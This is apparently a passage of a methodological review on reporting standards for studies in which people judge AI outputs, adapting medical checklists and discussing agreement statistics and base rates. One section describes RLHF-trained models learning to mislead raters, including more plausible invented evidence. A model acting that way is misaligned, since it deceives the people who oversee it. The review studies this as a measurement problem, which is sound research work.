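Severity is harder to carry over from diagnostic tests to AI outputs. Advanced disease is usually both more dangerous and easier to detect, so one scale can measure both, but errors in AI outputs don't follow this pattern. A single wrong character that is almost invisible can make a program delete a customer's data, while an obvious spelling mistake does no harm. Authors should therefore describe separately how serious the errors were and how hard they were to find.

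Few items on the list drop out entirely. Item 22 covers the interval between the two tests and any treatment given in between. Treatment has no counterpart, since a stored output does not recover or get worse, but the interval may still matter if the question was about something that changes, such as who holds an office. Item 25, on adverse events, would be empty in most rater studies, but not in those where raters had to read disturbing material. Item 20 covers patients' demographic and clinical characteristics. For outputs, the equivalents would be subject, length and format, and the demographic details would move to the description of the raters.

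*PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* observes that many STARD items would suit any study of patients. It considers others specific to accuracy studies, including the intended use of the test, the reference standard, cut-offs, blinding, missing results, and estimates with confidence intervals. These items also apply best to studies of people judging AI outputs. Researchers have measured how much some design choices distort medical results, but there is no direct evidence of how much the same choices distort results when people judge AI outputs. The effects may be larger or smaller.

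### When the model adapts to the rater

Training a language model on raters' verdicts might make its errors harder for raters to recognise, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance because radiologists have learned to recognise it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that trained models may pander to evaluators' biases. Wen and colleagues' finding that FA rose after RLHF also lends some support to this concern, although the cause of the rise is in doubt. A figure for rater accuracy could therefore go out of date as models are trained on raters' verdicts, and the study that produced it could contribute to this if its own verdicts later became training data.

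This is the main objection to treating raters as a diagnostic test, and it is serious. But medicine has a milder version of the problem. Patients who reach a specialist have often had other tests already, which changes the mix of cases the specialist sees. Item 7 covers this by requiring authors to say whether they identified patients by the results of previous tests.

Training on verdicts can work partly like such a filter. If the rater who catches 90% of glaring errors and 40% of subtle ones judges 50 of each, the rater catches 65 errors and misses 35, so FA is 35%. If training then removes exactly the errors that the rater caught, 5 glaring and 30 subtle ones remain, and another rater with the same abilities would miss about 53% of them. FA rises by 18 points even though the model has not learned any new way to mislead people.

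The comparison has a limit. Earlier medical tests can filter out cases but don't change the disease, while training can also create new kinds of errors, such as the more plausible invented evidence in Wen and colleagues' study.

A checklist for rater studies therefore needs an extra item. Authors should give the exact version of the model and the date it produced the outputs. They should also say whether its developers trained it on human verdicts and, if so, whether those verdicts came from the study's own raters or from people with similar backgrounds and instructions. The item should also cover reward models and substitutes for human verdicts, such as the two-test rule in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, so a yes or no is not enough.

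For commercial models the answer will often be "unknown", but reporting that is still useful because readers then know the model may have adapted to people like these raters.

This item fits within STARD. The model version and date belong under item 8, where authors already give recruitment dates because diseases and test procedures change over time. The question about training fits under item 7, next to the results of previous tests. STARD-AI sets a precedent for both because it covers software versions and training, although it applies them to the test rather than to what is being tested.

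However, readers cannot tell from a STARD report how long its result will remain valid. A team that wants to know whether raters are getting worse at judging a model has to test them again on later versions and report a separate two-by-two table for each version.

### Extending STARD

Korevaar and colleagues welcome extensions of STARD for particular fields, and say these should modify or interpret individual items without replacing the whole list. A version for raters could follow that model. Other groups have already adapted STARD for studies of dementia and of physical examinations.

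Anyone who wants to adapt STARD for studies of people judging AI outputs should first contact its executive committee, as Bossuyt and colleagues ask of groups interested in developing an extension. They also report that they have applied for a trademark on the name "STARD". The list has a Creative Commons licence, but Korevaar and colleagues describe it as permission to pass the list on unchanged and in whole. A rewritten version would probably need the STARD group's agreement, or else a different name and its own wording.

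## The case for starting from agreement between raters

STARD requires a reference standard, which some AI outputs may not have. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but psychiatrists may reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot replied well to someone who hints at suicide.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies by four language models to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together, the psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Differences between the replies accounted for only about 20% of the variation in scores for correctness, which meant conformity with clinical evidence. The rest came from differences between the raters and from error. No factor reached 30%, which is below the common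 minimum of 40%.

Some of this disagreement arose because the psychiatrists applied different standards when scoring whether a reply made the limits of an AI system clear. One gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4.

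Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement cannot resolve such differences, which seems too strong for this factor. The scores would probably have been much closer if the instructions had said whether a reply needs an explicit reminder, even if the psychiatrists still disagreed about that rule. But a team has to notice the disagreement before it can write the rule, and a team with only one psychiatrist would not have noticed it.

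Agreement between raters is a good starting point because researchers can measure it by giving several people the same outputs, without knowing which verdicts are right. Even where a correct answer exists, a developer can learn little from one rater's accuracy if the next rater would give different verdicts.

### What GRRAS covers

The medical guideline for studies of agreement between raters is *Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) were proposed* (Kottner, Audige and colleagues, 2011). Eight experts, a much smaller group than the one that developed STARD 2015, wrote its 15 items.

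GRRAS separates agreement from reliability, two properties that people often confuse. Reliability is how well the ratings tell the rated objects apart, measured as the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the objects. If two raters mark essays out of 10 and never differ by more than a point, they agree closely. Their reliability is high if the essays range from terrible to excellent, but low if every essay deserves a 7 or an 8, because the same one-point differences then make the marks nearly useless for ranking them.

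Many of the items in the *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* resemble STARD's. The main differences concern the raters:

| GRRAS item | What a study of AI outputs would report | Nearest item in STARD 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 4: rater population | Whom the raters represent, such as one company's annotators or programmers in general | None; the population of interest is the patients |
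| 6 and 11: planned and actual numbers | Numbers of raters, outputs and repeat verdicts | Number of patients |
| 7: sampling method | How the team chose the outputs and the raters | How the team chose the patients |
| 9: independence | Whether raters could see or discuss each other's verdicts | Blinding, which concerns the reference standard and clinical information |
| 12: characteristics | Training and experience of the raters, and features of the outputs | Patients' characteristics; readers' expertise only as advice under the index test |

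In a repeat verdict, which GRRAS calls a replicate, the same person judges the same output again. Without repeat verdicts, readers can't tell whether two raters differ because they apply different standards or because each is inconsistent.

GRRAS is under revision. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) describes a literature review that will inform its successor, GRRAS-COSMIN, which a wider group of experts will then refine. The review covers health, psychology and education, so it may miss much of what computer scientists have written about rating AI outputs.

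### A test set for pathologists

Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013) used GRRAS in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* to report in detail how they assembled biopsies for a study of pathologists.

The team started with 19,498 eligible biopsies and sampled at random within groups defined by the woman's age, the density of her breast tissue and the original diagnosis. They deliberately included extra cases of two difficult diagnoses, atypia (abnormal but not cancerous cells) and ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts). Three specialists diagnosed each case independently, then met to settle their disagreements. The team drew 240 of the 336 cases the specialists reviewed and divided them at random into four sets of 60, balanced for difficulty. They explained that 60 cases per set and 100 pathologists would give the study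 a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 4.8 percentage points between age groups in how often pathologists misdiagnosed the difficult cases.

A team studying AI outputs could follow almost the same steps, with subject and length in place of age and breast density. Oster and colleagues found GRRAS very helpful but suggested that reports also describe the population and database the cases came from and, in studies of accuracy, how the researchers established the reference diagnosis. STARD already includes this last item, and a team that follows GRRAS also needs it if it wants to know which raters were right.

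### Five questions to settle first

A checklist can come too late if researchers open it only when they write the paper. In *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), who advise researchers on statistics, describe a student who asked for help after collecting the data. Two raters had judged 2,625 stained spots in tissue from five blood vessels, and a third had judged images of the same vessels made by another technique. The third rater's results differed systematically from the others'. Since only that rater had used the images, and had read each one only once, nobody could separate the rater's effect from the technique's. As far as Gerke and colleagues know, the agreement results were never published.

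They recommend settling five questions before a study begins:

- Is the aim to measure agreement or reliability, and between raters or within one rater over time?
- Whom do the raters represent?
- Which other factors will the statistical model take into account?
- Which measures of agreement or reliability will the team calculate?
- What is the full plan for the analysis?

The answer to the second question affects the statistical analysis. A company that only wants to know about the three people who check its chatbot can treat them as the whole population. But if they stand for everyone it might hire, the analysis has to treat them as a sample, and a very small one. The student's study had a similar weakness in its material, because 2,625 spots from three patients are weak evidence about patients in general. Thousands of AI answers to a handful of prompts would have the same problem.

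### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who both approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the outputs. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for this, compares the observed agreement P<sub>o</sub> with the agreement P<sub>e</sub> expected if each rater kept the same approval rate but gave verdicts at random:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value depends heavily on how the verdicts split. In both invented samples below, two raters judge 100 outputs and agree on 90.

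| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 45 | 90 |
| Both reject | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first rater approves | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater approves | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Agreement on approvals | 90% | 95% |
| Agreement on rejections | 90% | 0% |

In sample A, each rater approves half the outputs, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.80. In sample B, each rater approves 95%, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly higher than the raters' actual agreement.

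Real data show the same pattern. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms discussed on social media, kappa fell to zero in some subsets because one annotator gave every item the same label. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), on translated benchmarks, includes a case in which all three annotators agreed on 84% of items, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.25.

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) attributes such results to kappa measuring reliability, not agreement. Kappa therefore falls when a sample contains little variety. Many researchers instead treat these results as a defect in kappa. The paper recommends publishing the full table of counts and calculating agreement separately for each verdict. Agreement on rejections is the chance that, if one rater rejects an output, the other does too. It equals 2*d*/(2*d*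 + *b* + *c*), where both raters reject *d* outputs, one rater alone rejects *b*, and the other alone rejects *c*.

In sample B this figure is zero, which a developer looking for faults would want to know. The negative kappa is at least a sign of this. Gwet's AC1, a popular alternative to kappa, estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to lopsided samples. It is 0.89 in sample B, higher than its 0.80 in sample A, even though the two raters in sample B never rejected the same output. AC1 is therefore a poor replacement for kappa when reported alone.

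Kappa can also fall because a model has improved, even if the raters' error rates stay the same. Suppose two raters both have the error rates of the lenient rater in the earlier example, who approves 40% of incorrect outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones, and that they err independently. When 60% of outputs are correct, they agree on 70% and kappa is 0.29. When 95% are correct, they agree on about 80%, but kappa drops to 0.11.

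Reports should therefore give the counts for each pair of raters, agreement on approvals and on rejections, and each rater's approval rate. If they add a coefficient, they should name it and give its confidence interval. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) comes close to this. It reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for each pair of raters, and the share of responses that each rater found appropriate (54%, 52% and 70%). The kappa for all three raters was 0.64, but with only 50 items its 95% interval ran from 0.47 to 0.79. On a common scale, that range includes both "moderate" and "substantial" agreement. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures in language research, James (2026) notes that not all researchers accept such labels.

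### When raters agree and are wrong

High agreement does not show that raters are accurate. In the first example, two lenient raters who each misjudge 22 of the 100 outputs are both 78% accurate. If they make exactly the same mistakes, their agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, but if they make their mistakes independently, they agree on about 70% of the outputs.

Disagreement between raters is more informative than agreement. When two raters give opposite verdicts on an output that is either correct or incorrect, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 30% of outputs, their average error rate is at least 15%, but even perfect agreement doesn't set an upper limit on that rate.

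Raters can share a blind spot. James warns that groups of similar experts may agree closely while amplifying each other's biases, and that tight deadlines can raise agreement because raters rely on the same superficial cues. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' pilot study may have shared a blind spot, since their verdicts correlated more strongly with each other than with true correctness.

Hiring more raters of the same kind does not help with errors they share, because the majority will make them too. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a language model can replace human annotators. It includes simulations in which the people and the model tend to make the same mistake, and acknowledges that such mistakes limit every test based on human annotations. Kundel and Polansky, in *Measurement of observer agreement*, accept agreement as a substitute for accuracy only occasionally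 and "with great care".

A checklist for rater accuracy therefore cannot be based on GRRAS alone. Readers need to see how verdicts compare with the correct answer when there is one, and a paper should present its results as agreement when there isn't. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, reports both agreement and accuracy for its human annotators. All three gave the same rating 81% of the time. Their accuracy averaged 91% on 210 examples, but this was measured against a more expert team's ratings, so it depends on how accurate that team was.

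### Checking the reference labels and planning the number of raters

Agreement between raters matters even in a study of accuracy, because people often supply the reference labels. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 pathologists with those of a panel of three specialists. The pathologists matched the panel 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia. Some of their apparent errors may be cases that nobody can classify with confidence. Before the specialists met, all three had agreed on only 75% of the 240 cases, and for atypia their own first diagnoses matched the panel's final one 80% of the time.

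Elmore and colleagues also used the participating pathologists' diagnoses to check the panel's. In 17 cases, the panel had at first been divided and its final diagnosis differed from the one most participants chose. Replacing those 17 reference diagnoses with the participants' choice, or leaving the cases out, changed the results little. Any team with several raters per output could do the same with little extra work. The check can't detect errors that the panel and the participants share, and Elmore and colleagues concede that they have no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do.

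Measuring agreement also helps a team decide how many raters to use. If *r* is the reliability of one rater's scores, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), provided that any further raters resemble the first ones. When Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists rated correctness, *r* was 0.20, which gives a reliability of 0.43 for their average score. It would take about 12 similar psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which Jafari and colleagues call excellent. That average would be more stable but not necessarily more correct, and Jafari and colleagues object that an average of conflicting clinical philosophies may not represent any psychiatrist's judgement.

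On a fixed budget, using more raters per output usually means judging fewer outputs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines this trade-off by repeatedly resampling existing ratings, and finds that adding ratings per item can be an efficient way to reach statistical significance. The method works only if the data show which ratings came from the same person, and public datasets often omit this. Including an anonymous code number for each rater would let other teams use the same data to plan their studies.

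## The case for a short list of design facts, and the doubt that lists work

Many AI papers leave out information more basic than a flow diagram or a table of agreement between raters. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 papers in which people judged long texts written by AI systems, such as summaries, stories and chatbot replies. Almost a quarter did not report how many people judged the texts. When papers omit this much, a list of simple facts may help more than an adaptation of STARD or GRRAS, because authors could complete it without a statistician's help.

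### What 284 papers reported

Mei and colleagues began with 9,172 papers from the main conferences on language technology between 2023 and 2025. They used keyword searches and a vote among three language models to narrow these to 1,891 that seemed to study long texts and use human judges. Two researchers and three students then read a sample from 2024 and 2025 and checked each paper against 20 criteria. The survey excluded translation and code generation, so its results don't cover studies in which people judge programs.

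| Fact | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Which qualities people judged | 98% |
| Number of outputs | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Anything about the raters' background | 71% |
| Instructions or guidelines | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Where the team recruited raters | 35% |
| How the team settled disagreements | 30% |
| Payment | 29% |

The median paper met 7 of the 20 criteria, only five papers met more than 13, and none met all 20. Only 9.6% gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval. None used a power analysis to calculate how many observations the study needed to detect an effect of a given size. Among papers with more than one rater, 51% reported how well the raters agreed. Reporting was not obviously better in papers that used human verdicts to check an automated judge.

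Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information about an item, even if it was too little to be useful, so these figures probably understate the gaps.

In another respect the criteria are strict, because some depend on what a team did, not only on what it disclosed. A team that disclosed picking 100 outputs for convenience would still fail the criterion on power analysis. No paper met that criterion, so 19 was in effect the highest possible score. Mei and colleagues accept that some criteria don't apply to every study, but they expect most studies to report 15 or 16, which is more than twice the median score.

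The five coders tested their agreement on five papers, and the published article gives two sets of results. Agreement on yes-or-no questions is 81% (kappa 0.51) in the methods section but 73% (kappa 0.54) in a later passage. For multiple-choice questions, kappa is 0.46 to 0.52 in the methods section and 0.25 to 0.3 in the later passage. Mei and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from different rounds of training or different ways of averaging. It matters little for the main result, because even if the coders had overlooked a reported fact in 27% of cases, that would add only about five items to the median.

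The later passage is a model paragraph that Mei and colleagues recommend as the minimum for reporting any human evaluation. In about 160 words, they describe their own study: how they developed the criteria, how many papers they read, who the coders were, how the coders trained, how well the coders agreed, which statistics they calculated and where to find the instructions. Its brevity is a good answer to authors who say they have no room for such details.

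For a study of rater accuracy, though, the 20 criteria omit some of the most important facts, including the base rate, the time limit and how the researchers established which outputs were correct. Wen and colleagues' study of misled raters would do well on the list because they described their raters in detail, but no criterion would have prompted them to add the weights and counts that readers needed.

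### When people are the judges and not the competitors

AI researchers also have a checklist for human baselines, in which people do the same task as an AI system so that researchers can compare the scores. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) base the checklist on recommendations they drew from research on measurement and on AI evaluation, and use it to review 115 baselines. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. In a summary for general readers, they add that many studies test too few people, or in effect give people and AI different tasks.

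*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, includes similar items. Developers who include a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any differences between the human test and the AI test.

The items about people apply equally well to raters, but the items about the comparison need to change. In a human baseline, the main worry is whether people and AI had the same questions, instructions and tools. A rater isn't competing with the model, so the rater doesn't need the same information. It matters more whether the rater worked under conditions like those in which people will judge such outputs in practice.

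A baseline can also stay useful for longer. As long as the questions don't change, a team can compare the same human scores with next year's model, whereas a team studying raters has to test them again on the new model's outputs. A checklist for rater studies could therefore borrow its items on recruitment and qualifications from these two documents, but would need its own items on the outputs and the reference standard.

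### A long form with some of the same gaps

*HEDS 3.0*, the datasheet for human evaluations by Belz and Thomson, is much longer than any of these lists. It has 62 numbered questions, and researchers answer 21 of them separately for each quality they evaluate. A study of fluency, relevance and correctness would need 104 answers.

Shimorina and Belz (2022), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet*, report that users found the first version mostly straightforward but considerable extra work. They were preparing a shorter form that would take half the effort. HEDS 3.0, a later version of the datasheet, has more questions than its predecessor, mainly because Belz and Thomson split existing questions to make them clearer. They say the work decreases substantially with each use.

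The extra length has some benefits. One question covers how researchers processed the raw verdicts, and an honest answer would have revealed Wen and colleagues' weights. But the question about time only has boxes to tick, so a team can record that raters had a time limit without saying how long it was. The number of evaluators leaves out anyone the researchers later excluded, so Wen and colleagues would enter 35 for the QuALITY task, although they hired 45. The form also has no question about the base rate or the reference standard, so it is incomplete for studies of accuracy.

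A short list with the right additions would therefore probably be more useful than HEDS to readers of accuracy studies. *Preregistering NLP Research* shows that a much shorter selection is possible, since it reproduces 20 questions from the first version of HEDS.

### The doubt that lists work

A better list is of little use if researchers ignore it. After STARD appeared in 2003, papers reported an average of only 1.4 more of its 25 items (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2). Even the top of that interval is less than a tenth of the list, and some of the gain might have happened anyway. Bossuyt and colleagues themselves conclude that a list is not enough to improve reporting substantially. STARD also had a formal consensus and the support of many journals, and a new list for rater studies would have neither.

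AI conferences already require checklists, and authors often fill them in carelessly. EMNLP, one of the largest conferences on language technology, published the checklists for its accepted papers in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. Authors who answer "no" are supposed to explain why, but in the main part of the conference 44.9% of these explanations were poor, often just a few words or nothing. In 6% of checklists, the answer to a general question contradicted the answer to one of its parts.

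A "yes" can be unreliable too. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), an analysis of 10,405 responses to an earlier checklist, found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, except for those with "yes" to every question. This is probably because some of their authors ticked every box regardless of what was in the paper. Still, most reviewers called the checklist useful, and reporting may have improved after its introduction.

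Mei and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely check whether authors have filled in such forms accurately. They also concede that documentation takes time, and that teams changing a model rapidly may reasonably put speed first. Shimorina and Belz identify the underlying problem, which is that authors do the work while follow-up researchers get most of the benefit. A checklist that nobody verifies could even do harm if readers take a full set of ticks to mean that somebody has checked the study.

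### Does enforcement help?

*European Radiology* began encouraging authors to follow STARD in mid-2017, while *Radiology* made reporting checklists compulsory in 2016. In *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (2022), Stahl, Tietz and colleagues scored accuracy studies that *European Radiology* published in 2015 and 2019. They did the same for *Radiology* in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* (2023).

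Papers reported 1.2 more items out of 29 in the journal that encouraged authors, and 2.2 more in the one that required a checklist. If the journals were otherwise similar, compulsion was worth about one extra item. This is a rough estimate, because the study of *Radiology* covered only 66 papers and the people scoring them knew when each had appeared. The results for single items are more interesting:

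| Item | *European Radiology* (encouraged), 2015 → 2019 | *Radiology* (required), 2015 → 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 21% → 50% | 38% → 96% |
| Whether the sample was consecutive, random or convenience | 45% → 54% | 56% → 93% |
| How the team handled undecided results | 17% → 6% | 28% → 22% |
| How the team handled missing results | 29% → 25% | 31% → 22% |
| Intended sample size and the reason for it | 7% → 4% | 5% → 11% |
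| Two-by-two table | 10% → 19% | 5% → 11% |

After the list had been compulsory for three years, almost every paper in *Radiology* had a flow diagram, but only 3 of 27 had a two-by-two table. Reporting of undecided and missing results did not improve at either journal. The requirement therefore had the least effect on some of the items that matter most in a study of raters. This may be because an editor can see at a glance whether a diagram is there, but has to read the paper to find out what happened to the "not sure" answers.

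Randomised trials suggest that checking whether manuscripts follow a reporting guideline matters more than asking authors to complete a checklist. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomised 1,689 manuscripts on animal research at the journal PLOS ONE. For half of them, the journal asked authors to complete a checklist for ARRIVE, the reporting guideline for such research. Nobody checked the completed checklists against the manuscripts. No accepted paper in either group complied fully, and of 38 subitems, only reporting of how the animals were kept improved, from 52% to 74%.

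Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested what happens when someone does check a manuscript against the guideline. All 24 manuscripts in their trial at BMJ Open already came with a checklist. For half of them, a researcher who knew the guideline well looked for eight core items in the text and asked the authors for whatever was missing. After revision, these manuscripts reported on average 1.43 more of the eight items than the others did (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58). That gain is large for a list of eight, but the trial was very small, and the team had to estimate scores for six manuscripts that the journal rejected.

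The evidence on checklists is mixed. Hair and colleagues cite studies in which reporting at ten Nature journals improved, relative to similar journals, after a checklist became compulsory at the first revision. But *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines*, which identified 31 ways of encouraging authors to follow guidelines, concludes that the usual journal policies, including requiring authors to submit a checklist, have not had the desired effect. A conference that adopts a list for rater studies should probably not expect much improvement unless it also finds someone to check the answers.

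The researcher who checked manuscripts in Blanco and colleagues' trial spent an average of 87 minutes on each. Mei and colleagues' automatic filter picked out 376 papers from EMNLP 2025 alone, and checking them at that pace would take about 545 hours. Scoring papers without doing more is quicker. Stahl and colleagues' reviewers at *European Radiology* needed a median of 19.5 minutes to score a paper on 29 items, so scoring 376 papers would take about 122 hours. A conference could reduce this further by checking only papers that make a claim about rater accuracy.

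Language models could do part of the work. When Mei and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini code 125 papers, it agreed with the human coders 94% of the time on whether a paper gave a measure of statistical uncertainty, but only 50% of the time on whether it included the raters' instructions. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better, but a conference should test them on its own papers before relying on them.

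### Releasing the verdicts

Authors could avoid much of the paperwork by releasing their data. For a study of raters, this could be a file with one row per verdict, listing code numbers for the output and the rater, the verdict, the time taken, the result from the reference standard and any weight used in the analysis. Anyone could then build the two-by-two table, calculate agreement, or see how FA changes if "not sure" counts as approval.

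Data are also easier to audit than a checklist. An author can tick "yes" without thinking, but a short script can check whether a data file reproduces the published error rates. With such a file, readers of Wen and colleagues' paper would not have had to estimate levels from a bar chart. Shared data also help with studies of reporting itself. Mei and colleagues released their annotations, and if these include the five papers used to test agreement, readers can work out which of the two sets of figures is right.

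However, a file of verdicts can't replace the list. It doesn't show what instructions the raters had, how the team chose the outputs, whether the reference standard is trustworthy, or how many people the team dismissed before the first verdict in the file. It also wouldn't have revealed the shortened stories in Wen and colleagues' training data, which other researchers found only by running the code. Some teams can't release everything, because a company owns the outputs or because raters might be identifiable, but they could at least publish the table of counts.

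There appears to be no direct evidence on whether requiring data makes studies of raters easier to verify. The argument for requiring data is still strong, because readers can use the data to answer some of the questions that radiology authors left open even when a checklist was compulsory.

### A shared set of outputs

Even complete reports may leave readers unsure why two studies disagree. Suppose one team finds an FA of 40% and another finds 25%, with different raters and different outputs. If both teams also have their raters judge the same 50 incorrect outputs, and the raters approve 40% and 38% of them, the difference between the studies probably comes from the outputs, not the raters. No description of the raters' education or experience could show this as directly. Oster and colleagues' test set of breast biopsies, assembled to compare pathologists, is a model from medicine for this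 kind of shared set.

Shared outputs have drawbacks that biopsies mostly don't. They go out of date as models improve and make different mistakes. Freelancers who work for several research teams may see the same items twice, and AI tools that help raters may have learned the answers once they are public. Somebody would have to replace the set regularly and keep part of it secret. Rating the shared items would also take paid time that a small study may not have. So a checklist should probably recommend shared outputs but not require them.

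### How to find out whether a list works

Most of these studies judged success by how many items a paper reported, which is a noisy measure. In *Reproducibility of the STARD checklist*, reviewers scored the same 32 articles twice, and the two totals for an article could be expected to differ by as much as four or five items out of 25. Counting items also weights them all equally, as Puljak conceded of her own team's score. A more practical outcome for a trial in rater studies could be whether an independent reader can rebuild the two-by-two table from what the authors provide and arrive at the published error rates.

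A conference could randomly assign papers to the usual review, to a short checklist that authors complete on their own, or to the same checklist with a trained person who compares it with the paper and the data. The people who try to rebuild the tables should not know which group a paper was in. If about 10% of papers pass now, as the figures from *Radiology* might suggest, and checking raises this to 30%, about 60 papers in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

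One conference may not receive enough studies of rater accuracy in a year, so a trial would have to include several. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* describes a randomised trial across several medical journals. Its organisers invited journals that endorsed a guideline but did not yet require authors to submit the checklist. AI conferences would be in roughly the same position if they adopted a new list.

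If no conference agrees to randomise, researchers could compare papers from before and after one conference introduces the list. They would also need a second conference that makes no change, because reporting can improve without a requirement, as it did at *European Radiology*. Mei and colleagues' criteria and annotations could supply part of the baseline for 2024 and 2025, but someone would have to return to the papers to record the base rate, the time limit and the reference standard.

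## Which outputs are sampled, and how the base rate moves the gap

The base rate is worth recording because the approval–correctness gap means little without it. The gap depends on the outputs as well as the raters, so two teams with equally good raters can publish very different gaps. This limits its use as a common headline number, even though it takes only two percentages to calculate and shows how much people overrate a model.

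### The gap as a formula

Raters approve the correct outputs that they don't wrongly reject, plus the incorrect ones that they wrongly accept. With c as the base rate,

approval rate = c(1 − FR) + (1 − c)FA

Subtracting c from both sides gives

gap = (1 − c)FA − c·FR

The overall error rate is the sum of the same two terms, (1 − c)FA + c·FR. Suppose that a group of raters accepts half of all incorrect outputs and rejects a fifth of the correct ones, so FA is 0.5 and FR is 0.2:

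| Base rate | Approval rate | Gap | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.59 | +0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | +0.01 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | −0.13 | 0.23 |

The raters are no better at a base rate of 0.7 than at 0.3. At 0.7, a paper could truthfully report that the approval rate almost exactly matches the share of correct answers, even though its raters still accept half of the wrong ones.

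As the base rate c rises, the gap falls in a straight line from FA, when every output is wrong, to −FR, when every output is right. It is zero when c = FA/(FA + FR), which is about 0.71 here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the same result for automated judges. In its example, FA is 0.3 and FR is 0.1, so the judge overrates models that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates better ones. A developer whose model improves past 75% could easily conclude that the judge has become stricter.

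The gap can even make a better group of raters look worse if the groups judge samples with different base rates. A better group, with an FA of 0.3 and an FR of 0.1, has a gap of 0.10 when half the outputs are correct. The first group's gap is only 0.01 at a base rate of 0.7. If both groups judge samples that are half correct, the first group's gap is 0.15, which is larger than the better group's 0.10.

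Readers can make this adjustment themselves if a paper prints FA, FR and the base rate. The gap and the base rate alone are not enough, because many pairs of FA and FR produce the same gap. If the paper also gives the overall error rate, readers can rebuild the two-by-two table as percentages, as with Wen and colleagues' results. They can then divide the wrong approvals by 1 − c to get FA and the wrong rejections by c to get FR.

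The formula also helps explain changes over time. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points after RLHF and the gap grew by 11.2 points. If the starting model was right about half the time, the evaluators' 40.8% error rate on its outputs implies that FA and FR added up to about 0.82. The fall in correctness alone would then have widened the gap by only about 1.5 points, so nearly all of the increase came from changes in FA and FR.

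### When raters change with the base rate

Recomputing the gap this way assumes that FA and FR stay the same when the base rate changes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* makes the same assumption about automated judges, on the grounds that researchers use the same judge and prompt throughout. This is reasonable for software that grades each response separately, but people remember the outputs they have just seen and may judge the next one differently as a result.

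Psychologists have studied this mostly with visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase. In the classic result, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Training doesn't remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners. If faults in AI outputs are like these targets, FA will rise as models improve and faults become rarer.

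*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. This increase in the evidence needed was larger in experiments that gave feedback on accuracy after every trial. Smaller studies found larger increases, so the average is probably somewhat inflated. About 140 comparisons were eligible, but Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half because papers did not report enough data on the others.

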